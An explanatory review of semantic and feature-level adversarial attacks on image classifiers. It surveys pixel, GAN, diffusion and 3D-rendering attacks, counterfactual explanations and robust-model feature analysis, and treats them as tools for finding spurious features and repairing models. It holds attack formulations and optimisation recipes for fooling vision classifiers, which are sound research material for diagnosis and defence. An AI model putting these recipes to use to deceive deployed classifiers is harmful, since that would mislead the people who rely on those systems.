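# Semantic and feature-level adversarial attacks as tools for diagnosing model failures

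## What is a semantic attack, and why use one to examine a model?

A semantic attack is a search for an input that makes a machine-learning model fail through a change a person can see and describe, such as another background, an added object, or a different texture or colour. Most work on semantic attacks concerns image classifiers. Researchers developed these attacks from about 2018 on, largely to show that defences against subtler attacks left models open to many others. Within a few years, researchers were also using them to diagnose models. A description of the change that broke a model may reveal what the model relies on, which helps people find and repair its faults.

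An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and assigns the image to one of a fixed list of classes. Many of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The last stage of such a network, the softmax, converts raw scores into a confidence for each class. The confidences are positive and sum to one. The model predicts the class with the highest confidence, and the prediction can be wrong even when that confidence is very high.

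### Pixel attacks

The ordinary adversarial example goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l. They measured the size of the whole change with a single number, called a norm. Theirs was the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, classify various photographs as ostriches with changes a person could hardly see. The true class of the attacked image is called the source class, and the wrong class the attacker aims for is called the target class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer.

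Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much faster method and explained why it works. Each pixel may move by at most ε, and the method moves it in whichever direction raises J, the cost that training is supposed to lower. The perturbation is therefore η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If n inputs each shift by ε in the direction of their weight's sign, and the weights have an average magnitude m, the sum shifts by εmn. A colour photograph easily has more than 100,000 inputs, so shifts too small to notice add up to a large one at the output. On the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the answer. Researchers are still studying this weakness, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial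 Perturbations* (2026).

A person can usually learn very little from one of these perturbations, and a small experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues illustrates why. They trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear model, the most damaging perturbation is known exactly and consists of the sign of each weight, printed as an image. Adding it at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern was quite visible at that strength and showed which way each pixel pushes the decision, but a person looking at it would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Making the pattern easier to see would not help, because nobody can put it into words.

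Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, concluded that pixel perturbations look like noise or mild texture to a person and reveal little about a particular network beyond the fact that it can be fooled. This is perhaps a little harsh, since researchers did learn something general from pixel attacks, including the point about linearity. But these attacks don't help an engineer predict which photographs of bees the network will misclassify. That holds even if the noise carries what later work calls non-robust features, which are real regularities that people can't recognize, because nobody can look for a feature in the world without being able to recognize it.

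### Changes a person can describe

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) introduced the term in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, using a very crude method. They shifted the hue and saturation of small photographs at random, kept the brightness fixed, and searched for shifts that fooled the model. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard network of the time, fell to 5.7% on the recoloured images. Anyone can describe the change, since the object is the same and only the colours are wrong. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, and Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, soon made narrower edits. They altered chosen attributes, such as the hair colour in a portrait, until a classifier or a face-recognition system failed.

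A feature-level attack is a semantic attack that optimises the latent of a generator, a network that produces images. The latent is the vector or internal activations from which the image is produced. Small changes to the latent tend to change whole features of the picture, while small changes to pixels add speckle. Casper and colleagues wanted attacks that a person could describe and that would keep working when the surroundings changed, since otherwise the description would apply to only a single picture. They compare these attacks to the eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings, which startle many predators against many backgrounds and can be described in one word.

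Without a small-norm limit on the perturbation, it is harder to establish that the model has made a mistake. A tiny perturbation preserves the original image's true label, but a large one may change it. If the altered image now shows a fly, a classifier that outputs "fly" is correct. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, introduced what is now the usual criterion. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's output and o(x) is the label given by an oracle, in practice a person. Norm-bounded examples are a special case. For the oracle, Song and colleagues used the majority vote of five online workers, who could also reject an image as belonging to no class. As a check, they had workers label ordinary handwritten digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes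 were correct.

The wider criterion includes failures that the older one excludes. Song and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to misclassify no more than 5.8% of images when each pixel changed by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. They generated new digits from scratch that this classifier got wrong, and people confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of them. These failures didn't violate the guarantee, which covered only small changes to existing images.

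Later definitions differ mainly in how strict they are:

- Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles and could abstain when unsure. An attack counted only if every human judge agreed on the label and the model gave the other one with high confidence.
- *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) was more permissive and admitted unrealistic images as long as a person could recognise the class.
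- Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a sentence. The attack must produce an image that fits the sentence and that the model assigns to a conceptually different class.
- Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, add a demand for stealth: people should rate the altered image as no more modified than an original, within a set tolerance. They tested six colour-based and diffusion-based attacks on 346 participants, and all six failed.

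That last result matters much less for diagnosis than it does to someone worried about intruders. Casper and colleagues state explicitly that their disguised attacks are meant to help a person learn which realistic features cause mistakes, and a change that nobody notices would defeat that purpose.

### Failures that a test set does not reveal

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images held back from training. Consider a hypothetical model that is 30% accurate on a subgroup making up 0.5% of the data and 90% accurate on everything else. Its overall accuracy is 0.995 × 90% + 0.005 × 30% = 89.7%. In a test set of 10,000 images, the subgroup contributes about 50 images and 35 errors, instead of the 5 expected at 90% accuracy, out of some 1,030 errors in total. The loss of 0.3 points is no larger than the standard error of the overall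 accuracy, so an engineer looking only at that number would not notice the problem or have much reason to fix it.

A model makes a systematic error when it has a high error rate on a subgroup whose members share a describable property. *SafeFix* (2025), which describes a method for repairing such errors, defines them as rare when the subgroup makes up less than a small fraction of the training data, such as 5%, and accuracy on it falls below the average by more than a chosen margin. In its example, a classifier for "wearing lipstick" does badly on smiling people with red hair.

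An error can go unnoticed even when it isn't rare. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They measured it by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 on patients without one. The untreated patients, who are the ones in danger, made up a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, but the labels did not distinguish them. In this literature, the collapsed lung is called the core feature, because it belongs to the class, and the drain is called a spurious feature, because it only tends to occur with the collapsed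 lung in the training data.

Worse, a test set drawn from the same hospitals will usually contain the same drains, so a model that relies on them will score higher. Casper (2024), in *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, points out more generally that test sets can reinforce a dataset's biases and miss failures outside it. Some combinations of objects will not occur in any test set of reasonable size.

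An attack avoids this problem by building a failing image instead of waiting for one to appear. Brown and colleagues distinguish expected performance from worst-case performance, and an attack provides evidence only about the worst case. It can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it, if at all.

### From a failing image to a repaired model

A diagnosis that an engineer can act on has four steps:

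1. Find an input on which the model fails.
2. Name the feature responsible.
3. Predict failures on new inputs that have the feature, and check the prediction.
4. Repair the model.

The chest X-ray study completed three of these without an attack. A radiologist read the network's errors, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and formed a hypothesis. The group then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains and measured the difference in the network's performance between cases with and without them. The network still had to be repaired.

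An attack is only the first step. It produces an image that the model gets wrong, but the cause could be a feature other than the most noticeable one. *Waterbirds*, for example, is a standard test collection of land birds and water birds set against land or water. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method that describes groups of errors by human concepts, found that the water background, the obvious explanation, could not alone account for the model's errors on land birds over water. The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it names what causes the model's output. Casper and colleagues raised the same doubt about their own images, asking whether these fooled the network because of the features people could see or because of some hidden pattern.

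Researchers can test whether a named feature causes an error by adding it to a fresh image. If it is the cause, the error should appear, as it did when Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee and the network's answer changed to "fly". Researchers can also compare an image with a counterfactual image, an edited copy that differs in one chosen respect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's internals can guide debugging only if it is falsifiable, with predictable effects of an intervention and clear criteria for success or failure. The same standard seems right for claims about input features. The claim that a traffic light beside a bee yields "fly" can be tested quickly, while almost any result would fit the claim that the model has trouble with bees.

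Identifying the right attribute matters even more for repairing a model than for predicting its failures. *SafeFix* generates synthetic images of the subgroup on which the model fails, filters them with a vision-language model and retrains the classifier on them. If someone has identified the wrong attribute, the new images will show the wrong subgroup.

### The tools

Most of the images come from generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones, until the fakes are good. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Text-to-image models, many of which are diffusion models, generate images from a written prompt, so an attacker can ask directly for "a bee next to a traffic light". CLIP, which OpenAI released in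 2021, converts images and sentences into vectors that lie close together when the sentence fits the image, so it can score how well a description matches a picture.

Examining the inside of a classifier usually starts with the activations of its penultimate layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before the class scores. The network treats images with similar activations in this layer alike. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by these activations, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a low-error group and 17% of those in a high-error group, although the grouping algorithm had no information about drains.

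Feature visualisation finds or synthesises the image that most activates a unit inside a network. Such images can suggest what the unit represents, but their coherence does not establish that it represents a concept. In early work, Szegedy and colleagues found that the dataset images that most activated a random mixture of units looked just as coherent as those for a single unit.

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel of one image by its estimated influence on the output. The simplest version is the gradient of the model's confidence in a class with respect to the pixels. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that this gradient is closely related to an attack, because under the standard training loss, the fast pixel attack of 2014 moves each pixel value opposite to the sign of the gradient at that pixel.

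Adversarial training trains a model on perturbed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean and perturbed digits, and the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. A network trained this way is a robust model, meaning that small perturbations rarely change its output.

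A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone deliberately plants in a model. Its trigger is the input feature that sets it off, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Trojans began as a security problem, but Casper uses them to test diagnostic tools because the experimenter knows in advance what the tools should find.

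## How can an attack change the content of an image?

A pixel attack adjusts the individual pixel values of an existing picture. To change what the picture shows, an attacker needs a tool that turns a fairly short list of numbers into an image, so that changing the numbers changes the content. GANs, diffusion models and 3D graphics software can all do this. The attacker then searches for numbers that produce an image the classifier gets wrong.

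### Searching a generator's latent space

Write G(z) for the image that a generator G produces from a latent z. The search usually runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting latent z⁰, either at random or so that G(z⁰) reproduces a given photograph.
2. Generate G(z) and run the classifier f on it.
3. Compute a loss that falls as the classifier's confidence in the target class rises.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The generator and the classifier are both differentiable, so the chain rule carries the gradient from the classifier's output through the pixels to the latent.
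5. Move z a small step against the gradient and go back to step 2, until the classifier outputs the target class.
6. Keep the image only if it still shows the source class.

Written as an optimisation problem, this is:

minimise −log f(y_target | G(z)) over z, subject to o(G(z)) = y_source

Here f(y | x) is the classifier's confidence in class y for image x. The constraint is hard to optimize directly because the oracle o is a person and has no gradient. Attackers therefore use a substitute for o during the search and ask people to judge the results afterwards. The same search can produce a patch to insert into a photograph rather than a whole image, and some attacks search over text prompts instead of latents.

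Song and colleagues used a class-conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class label as well as a latent, so that they could request a handwritten 3 and then vary its appearance. This kind of GAN comes with an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to recognise the class of an image. They minimised L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where the λs are weights and the terms are:

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | G(z, y_source)), which pushes the attacked classifier towards the target class.
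- L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), which keeps z near its random starting point. Each of the m coordinates can move by ε at no cost. Without this term, the search might end at the same picture every time.
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | G(z, y_source)), which keeps the auxiliary classifier confident that the image shows the source class.

L₂ substitutes for the human oracle. It helps only if c and f make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues hypothesized that c and f do.

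They attacked robust models on three tasks and had people label the resulting images. The attack succeeded on 85.2% of handwritten digits, 84.2% of house numbers and 91.1% of faces, which the model classified by gender. Small pixel perturbations fooled the same models 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time. The comparison is loose because the pixel attacks could aim for any wrong answer, but it suggests that training against small perturbations gave these models little protection against this attack.

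In the attack on a certified digit classifier, human checkers recognised 96.3% of the generated 8s as 8s but only 57.3% of the generated 1s as 1s. Many of the classifier's supposed failures on 1s therefore occurred because the generator had produced images that people didn't recognise as 1s.

The digits that passed the check mostly fooled only the model under attack. A network with the same architecture but no adversarial training classified 95.1% of them correctly. They therefore provide evidence about one particular model, which is required for diagnosis. But an image made from scratch has no original to compare it with, so nobody can identify a change that caused the error.

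### Changing named attributes

Joshi and colleagues started from real photographs. They used generators that take a face x and a list of numbers a, each controlling one attribute, such as age or eyeglasses. The attack optimises a instead of z until the classifier's prediction changes. Their target was a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They attacked 500 test images, mostly with Fader Networks, a type of generator designed for editing attributes. They also tried ten random settings of a for each image and kept the most damaging one.

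| Sliders | Accuracy after optimisation | Accuracy after the worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |

The gap between the two columns shows that these are worst cases. Most slider settings did little harm, and the optimiser had to find the ones that did. The result also depended on the generator. With AttGAN and five sliders, random settings did more harm than optimised ones, with accuracy at 32.8% for random settings and 70.4% for optimised ones.

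Using more sliders makes the attack stronger but the failure harder to diagnose. With three sliders, the classifier mislabels almost every face, but any of the three changes could be responsible. Another problem is that the scoring compares the classifier's prediction with the label of the original photograph. This assumes that no slider changed the apparent gender of the face, but a nose-shape slider plausibly could.

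### Rendering a scene

A 3D renderer computes an image from a model of an object, a camera and some lights. Turning the object doesn't change what it is, so its true class is much less in doubt than that of a GAN-generated image. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li et al., 2018) searches over six numbers w, three for the object's position and three for its rotation, to maximise f_t(R(w)), the classifier's confidence in target class t for the rendered image R(w). Standard renderers are not differentiable, so the paper estimates the gradient by moving each number slightly up and down and dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the two values.

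"Strike (with) a Pose" attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by changing the poses of 30 objects from traffic scenes, including a school bus and a fire truck. The classifier was right on 83% of ordinary views of these objects, but its median accuracy across objects was 3.09% on random poses. The targeted attacks aimed for the 50 most common wrong answers for each object. Gradient search reached its target in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. When the classifier got a pose right, tilting the object by about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause an error.

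The 3.09% figure sounds worse than it is, because the random poses included buses flipped upside down or very close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The figure for small tilts seems more worrying to me, because small tilts are closer to what a camera would see in ordinary driving.

Unlike the failures on the digits, these failures carried over to other models. Two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, also got more than 99% of the poses wrong that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, although they usually gave a different wrong answer. One explanation is that ImageNet contains few photographs of objects in unusual poses. If so, the fault lies in the training data, and switching to another model trained on the same photographs would not help.

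In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used rendering more to find patterns of failure than to find worst cases. The user chooses 3D objects and controls such as background, zoom, orientation and texture. The software then renders many combinations and records the classifier's prediction for each. They tested a ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Giving objects the skin of an animal, such as a zebra or a crocodile, cut accuracy by 90–95% on images the model had previously classified correctly. Combining controls also exposed narrower failures. For example, the model usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom against one sunlit mountain background.

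Leclerc and colleagues' best example is a coffee mug. The model's accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible, and they noticed that the mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee. They guessed that the model relied partly on the coffee, and wrote a control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. With the viewpoint fixed, the model's prediction stayed the same for every liquid in only 20.7% of the views. The model was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and other mixtures shifted its predictions towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". One weakness of the example is that the model recognised this mug only 13.4% of the time even on a plain white background.

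Rendered images could also mislead if the model were reacting to flaws in the graphics. To check this, Leclerc and colleagues selected five renderings of each object that the model had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then recreated the scenes in a real room and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the model was either correct on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

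### Attacks and counterfactual explanations

An attack changes the classifier's output while the true class stays the same. A counterfactual explanation also shows a change to the input that would change the output, but the true class may change too. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and the label changes to "dog" when the animal is given a dog's ears and snout. The edited photograph is a good counterfactual explanation, but it fails as an attack because the animal now looks like a dog.

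Both searches raise the confidence in a chosen class, but the attack requires that o(x′) = o(x), while the counterfactual explanation penalizes the difference between x′ and x. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no single definition covers all the kinds of counterfactual explanation in use.

A counterfactual explanation therefore shows what the classifier responds to, but someone still has to judge whether that response is a fault. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls a counterfactual strong if it is the nearest input with a different output, and weak if it is just some input with a different output. A strong counterfactual guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the output. Practical algorithms may not find one, and a weak counterfactual guarantees nothing about other nearby inputs.

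### StylEx: one attribute at a time

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), trains a generator to explain one particular classifier. The generator is a StyleGAN2, a type of GAN in which one internal coordinate often controls one visible attribute. An ordinary StyleGAN2 may not capture details that matter to the classifier, so StylEx gives the generator the classifier's output as an extra input. The training loss also penalises any difference between the classifier's output on a real image and its output on the generator's reconstruction.

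A second procedure then looks for the coordinates that matter:

1. Shift each coordinate up and down on a set of images and record how the classifier's score for the chosen class changes.
2. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
3. Set aside the images on which that one change had a large effect.
4. Repeat with the remaining images.

Changing up to ten of the selected attributes flipped the output on 93.9% of images for a classifier of perceived age and 91.2% for a classifier of sick and healthy leaves. For cats and dogs, the same number of changes flipped only 25%, and it took 40 attributes to reach 94%. For retinal scans, the success rate was 100% when the classifier was part of the training and zero when it was left out. Without it, the classifier labeled every generated scan healthy.

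The top attributes for the retinal classifier matched known signs of disease. An edit that adds such signs may well change the true class, so it explains the classifier without exposing a fault. The top attribute for the age classifier was glasses. Putting glasses on someone does not make them older, so the same method in effect produced an attack. *Explaining in Style* warns that its edits explain what the classifier has learned, which may be a bias, and not what determines the true label.

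### DiG-IN: changing the object or the background

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, so it doesn't need to train a new generator for every classifier. With a deterministic sampler, the final image depends only on the initial noise and the text inputs at each denoising step. The method can therefore backpropagate through the whole denoising process and optimise the noise and text inputs together.

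To make a counterfactual image, they first find inputs that reproduce the original photograph x̂. They then replace the class name in its caption and optimise. Leaving out a similar term for the latents, they maximise:

log f(y | x) − w · ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (x − x̂)‖²

S is a mask that is about 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and w is a weight. The penalty therefore applies only to the background, so the attack can change the object's shape and colour.

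Their clearest case began with a search for images on which two classifiers disagree. One was CLIP, which chose the class whose name best matched the image, and the other was a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet. The search produced images of stone arch bridges, which belong to ImageNet's "viaduct" class but which CLIP labelled "steel arch bridge". CLIP makes the same error on 14% of the real viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

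Augustin and colleagues then edited some of the misclassified photographs until CLIP classified them as viaducts. The edits changed the shape of the arch, so the researchers concluded that CLIP seems to tell the two classes apart by that shape. This is the reverse of an attack, since it starts from an error and looks for the change that corrects it. The conclusion is plausible, but the mask controls only where the image changes, so someone still had to look at the bridges and decide that the arch was the important difference.

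The method can also produce attacks. Maximising an internal feature that a classifier associates with great white sharks changed the surface of the water in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The classifier then labelled the images "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still plainly visible and there was no shark.

### Entanglement

A generator is entangled when moving one latent direction changes several attributes at once. Suppose a step of size t along some direction changes attribute a₁ by αt and attribute a₂ by βt. If s is the classifier's score, then for small steps:

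Δs ≈ t · (α · ∂s/∂a₁ + β · ∂s/∂a₂)

The experimenter observes only the total, Δs, and cannot tell how much each attribute contributed. For example, a slider labelled "glasses" might also add faint wrinkles. If moving it changes an age classifier's output, the experimenter may attribute the change to the glasses when the classifier relies entirely on the wrinkles and real glasses would have no effect.

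This problem is especially likely with spurious features. If glasses and wrinkles occur together in the photographs, a classifier may learn to use one as a sign of the other, and a generator trained on similar photographs may learn to draw them together. The generator used to test the classifier then reproduces the correlation that the experimenter wants to investigate.

Joshi and colleagues met this difficulty when they trained generators with several sliders, and concluded that attributes cannot be perfectly separated in practice. They tried chaining single-attribute generators instead, which made training easier but the attack weaker. The gender classifier's accuracy was 18–20% under this attack, compared with 1–3% with joint sliders.

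StylEx was partly a response to earlier methods that changed every relevant attribute together. To test whether its attributes were distinct, people were shown two animated examples of one attribute and chose which of two others showed the same attribute. For cats and dogs, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 65% for attributes selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2. Another group described the most prominent change in a few words, and their descriptions shared a word for all but one of the attributes. These are good results, but they concern the change that people notice most, and a classifier might respond to a fainter change that came with it.

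Rendering avoids much of the problem because the software stores pose, texture and background separately, but some factors still change together. Tilting a mug towards the camera also reveals what is in it, so Leclerc and colleagues had to hold the viewpoint fixed while they changed the liquid. Rendering also requires someone to think of each factor beforehand and build it.

Diffusion models have made edited images far more realistic, but unwanted changes remain. In a user study by Augustin and colleagues, participants judged that DiG-IN's edits changed mainly the class object in 89.1% of cases, compared with 73.8% for an earlier diffusion method. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between making the requested change faithfully and preserving the identity of the original. They note that a standard diffusion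 model has no compact latent for controlling meaning, and that text instructions are often too imprecise to replace one. They therefore add an encoder that summarises the original image's content, and hold this summary fixed while changing the requested attribute.

Rasal and colleagues measure several kinds of error separately. They pass an image through the generator without requesting an edit and measure how much it changes. They also make an edit, reverse it, and compare the result with the original. Finally, they use a separate predictor to check that the requested attribute changed. The first test is especially useful for diagnosis, since a classifier that changes its answer on an unedited reconstruction is responding to changes the generator introduced.

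The goals also conflict. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) asks for changes that are small but not too subtle. Ideally, it also wants only one concept altered per image, and a varied set of images that together cover everything the classifier relies on. Separating the concepts was still a research goal in 2026, for example in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026).

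## What do adversarially robust models show about spurious features?

Most of the attacks described so far need a generator or a renderer, because changing the pixels of a photograph to fool an ordinary classifier usually produces noise. Changing the pixels to activate one of a robust model's internal features, by contrast, tends to alter the picture in a way people recognise. From 2020 on, several groups used this property to search ImageNet for spurious features. However, robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones, so the model that is easy to inspect is usually not the one people plan to use.

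### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that pixel attacks exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if E[y · f(x)] > 0, meaning that it correlates with the label on average.
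- f is robustly useful if E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0, meaning that it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ of each image.
- f is non-robust if it is useful but an attacker can cancel or reverse the correlation.

Ordinary training lowers the loss by using any useful feature, robust or not. To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

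1. Take a training image and choose a target class t.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier outputs t. A person still sees the original object.
3. Label the perturbed image t.
4. Train a new classifier on these images and test it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

They did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

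| Training labels | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result in the last row is the most convincing. Suppose the rule is that every dog gets the label "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs cats, and would do far worse than guessing. The 43.7% must therefore come from the perturbations. With random labels, visible content may contribute slightly, because a perturbation towards "cat" may add a faint trace of something visibly catlike. An analysis by Gabriel Goh, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, found that this effect could account for a small part of the accuracy.

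In the reverse experiment, they started from an unrelated picture for each training image and changed it until it produced nearly the same penultimate-layer activations in a robust model. The new images should contain little useful information beyond the robust model's features. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way was fairly accurate and somewhat resistant to pixel attacks, although it had never seen an attack.

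Non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. The cause is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody can expect an explanation of it to be both faithful and meaningful to people. That seems right for a complete explanation. But an ordinary classifier may use bird feeders as well as patterns people can't see, and an engineer can still discover that it uses the bird feeders.

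### Why robust features look meaningful

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the penultimate layers of ordinary and robust networks. They took two unrelated photographs, x₁ and x₂, and changed the pixels of x₁ to minimise the distance between its activations in that layer and those of x₂. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image had almost the same activations as x₂ but still looked like x₁. With a robust ResNet-50, it came to look like x₂, even for kinds of object that were absent from the training data.

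They then changed images to maximise one activation at a time. The changes were meaningless to a person on the ordinary network, but on the robust one they formed recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. The same activation gave the same pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that produced the highest activation. Engstrom and colleagues did this without the constraints that earlier work had added to make such pictures legible. Those constraints favour natural-looking images, which makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network.

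Robust training forces the network to give stable answers under changes that people barely notice, so a large change in an activation requires a large change in the image. That large change could still be noise, but Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple case that shows why robust training also makes the direction of the change more meaningful. In this case, two classes have Gaussian distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same variances. If the coordinates are independent, the best classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, and these weights are also the gradient of the classifier's score.

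Take a hypothetical example with two coordinates. The first averages ±1 with variance 1, and the second averages ±0.2 with variance 0.01. The weights are 1 and 20, so the gradient lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the classes are only 0.4 apart. This coordinate is very useful but not robust, because a shift of 0.4 turns a typical value for one class into a typical value for the other. Under a slight simplification, robust training has the effect of replacing each variance s with

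s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the perturbations used in training grow. With λ = 10, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. The gradient now points much more nearly from one class towards the other. In an image, moving from one class towards another should look like adding features of the second class.

Attribution maps of robust models are also easier to read, and they should be steadier, because an attack that changes a model's answer must also change its maps. This holds for attribution methods that divide up a class score exactly, so that the map for class c sums to the score f_c(x). If an attack changes the answer from y to y′, it must erase y's original lead of f_y(x) − f_y′(x), so the maps for the two classes must change by at least that much in total. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved this bound in *Proper Network Interpretability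 Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. They then trained networks to keep their maps stable, without the usual adversarial loss, and the networks also became robust to pixel attacks.

### From neurons to a list of spurious features

Each neuron in the penultimate layer of a robust model can thus act as a rough detector for a visible feature. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) used these detectors to describe the errors of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its method, Barlow, runs each image through a robust ResNet-50 and records the 2,048 penultimate activations. For each class, it selects the 20 activations that carry the most information about whether the ordinary model was wrong. It then fits a small decision tree that splits the images into groups with high and low error rates.

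The ordinary model misclassified 30.9% of photographs labelled "purse". When one neuron's activation was low, the error rate rose to 41.8%, and that group contained 64% of all the errors on purses. To find out what the neuron detected, Singla and colleagues looked at the images that activated it most, at heatmaps of where in each image it responded, and at a "feature attack", which changes the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. All three indicated a buckle, which is a core feature because it is part of a purse, but the model seemed to rely on it too much. Among the images that the model classified as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, the error rate rose from 20.9% to 31.8% when activation was low in a neuron that detects dog collars, a spurious feature.

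Barlow starts from errors, so it misses a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore ignored errors and chose the neurons that contribute most to each class:

1. For each class, multiply each neuron's average activation in a robust ResNet-50 by its weight in the class score, and keep the five neurons with the largest products.
2. Show people the five images that excite each neuron most, with heatmaps and feature attacks. The attack helps when a heatmap is ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the attack amplified the wires.
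3. Ask five online workers whether the neuron responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them choose one of the last two, label the feature spurious.
4. Take the 65 training images of the class that excite the neuron most, and use its heatmap on each as a mask m, with values from 0 to 1.
5. Replace each image x with x + σ(z ⊙ m), where z is random noise and σ sets its strength.
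6. Measure how far the accuracy of the model under examination falls.

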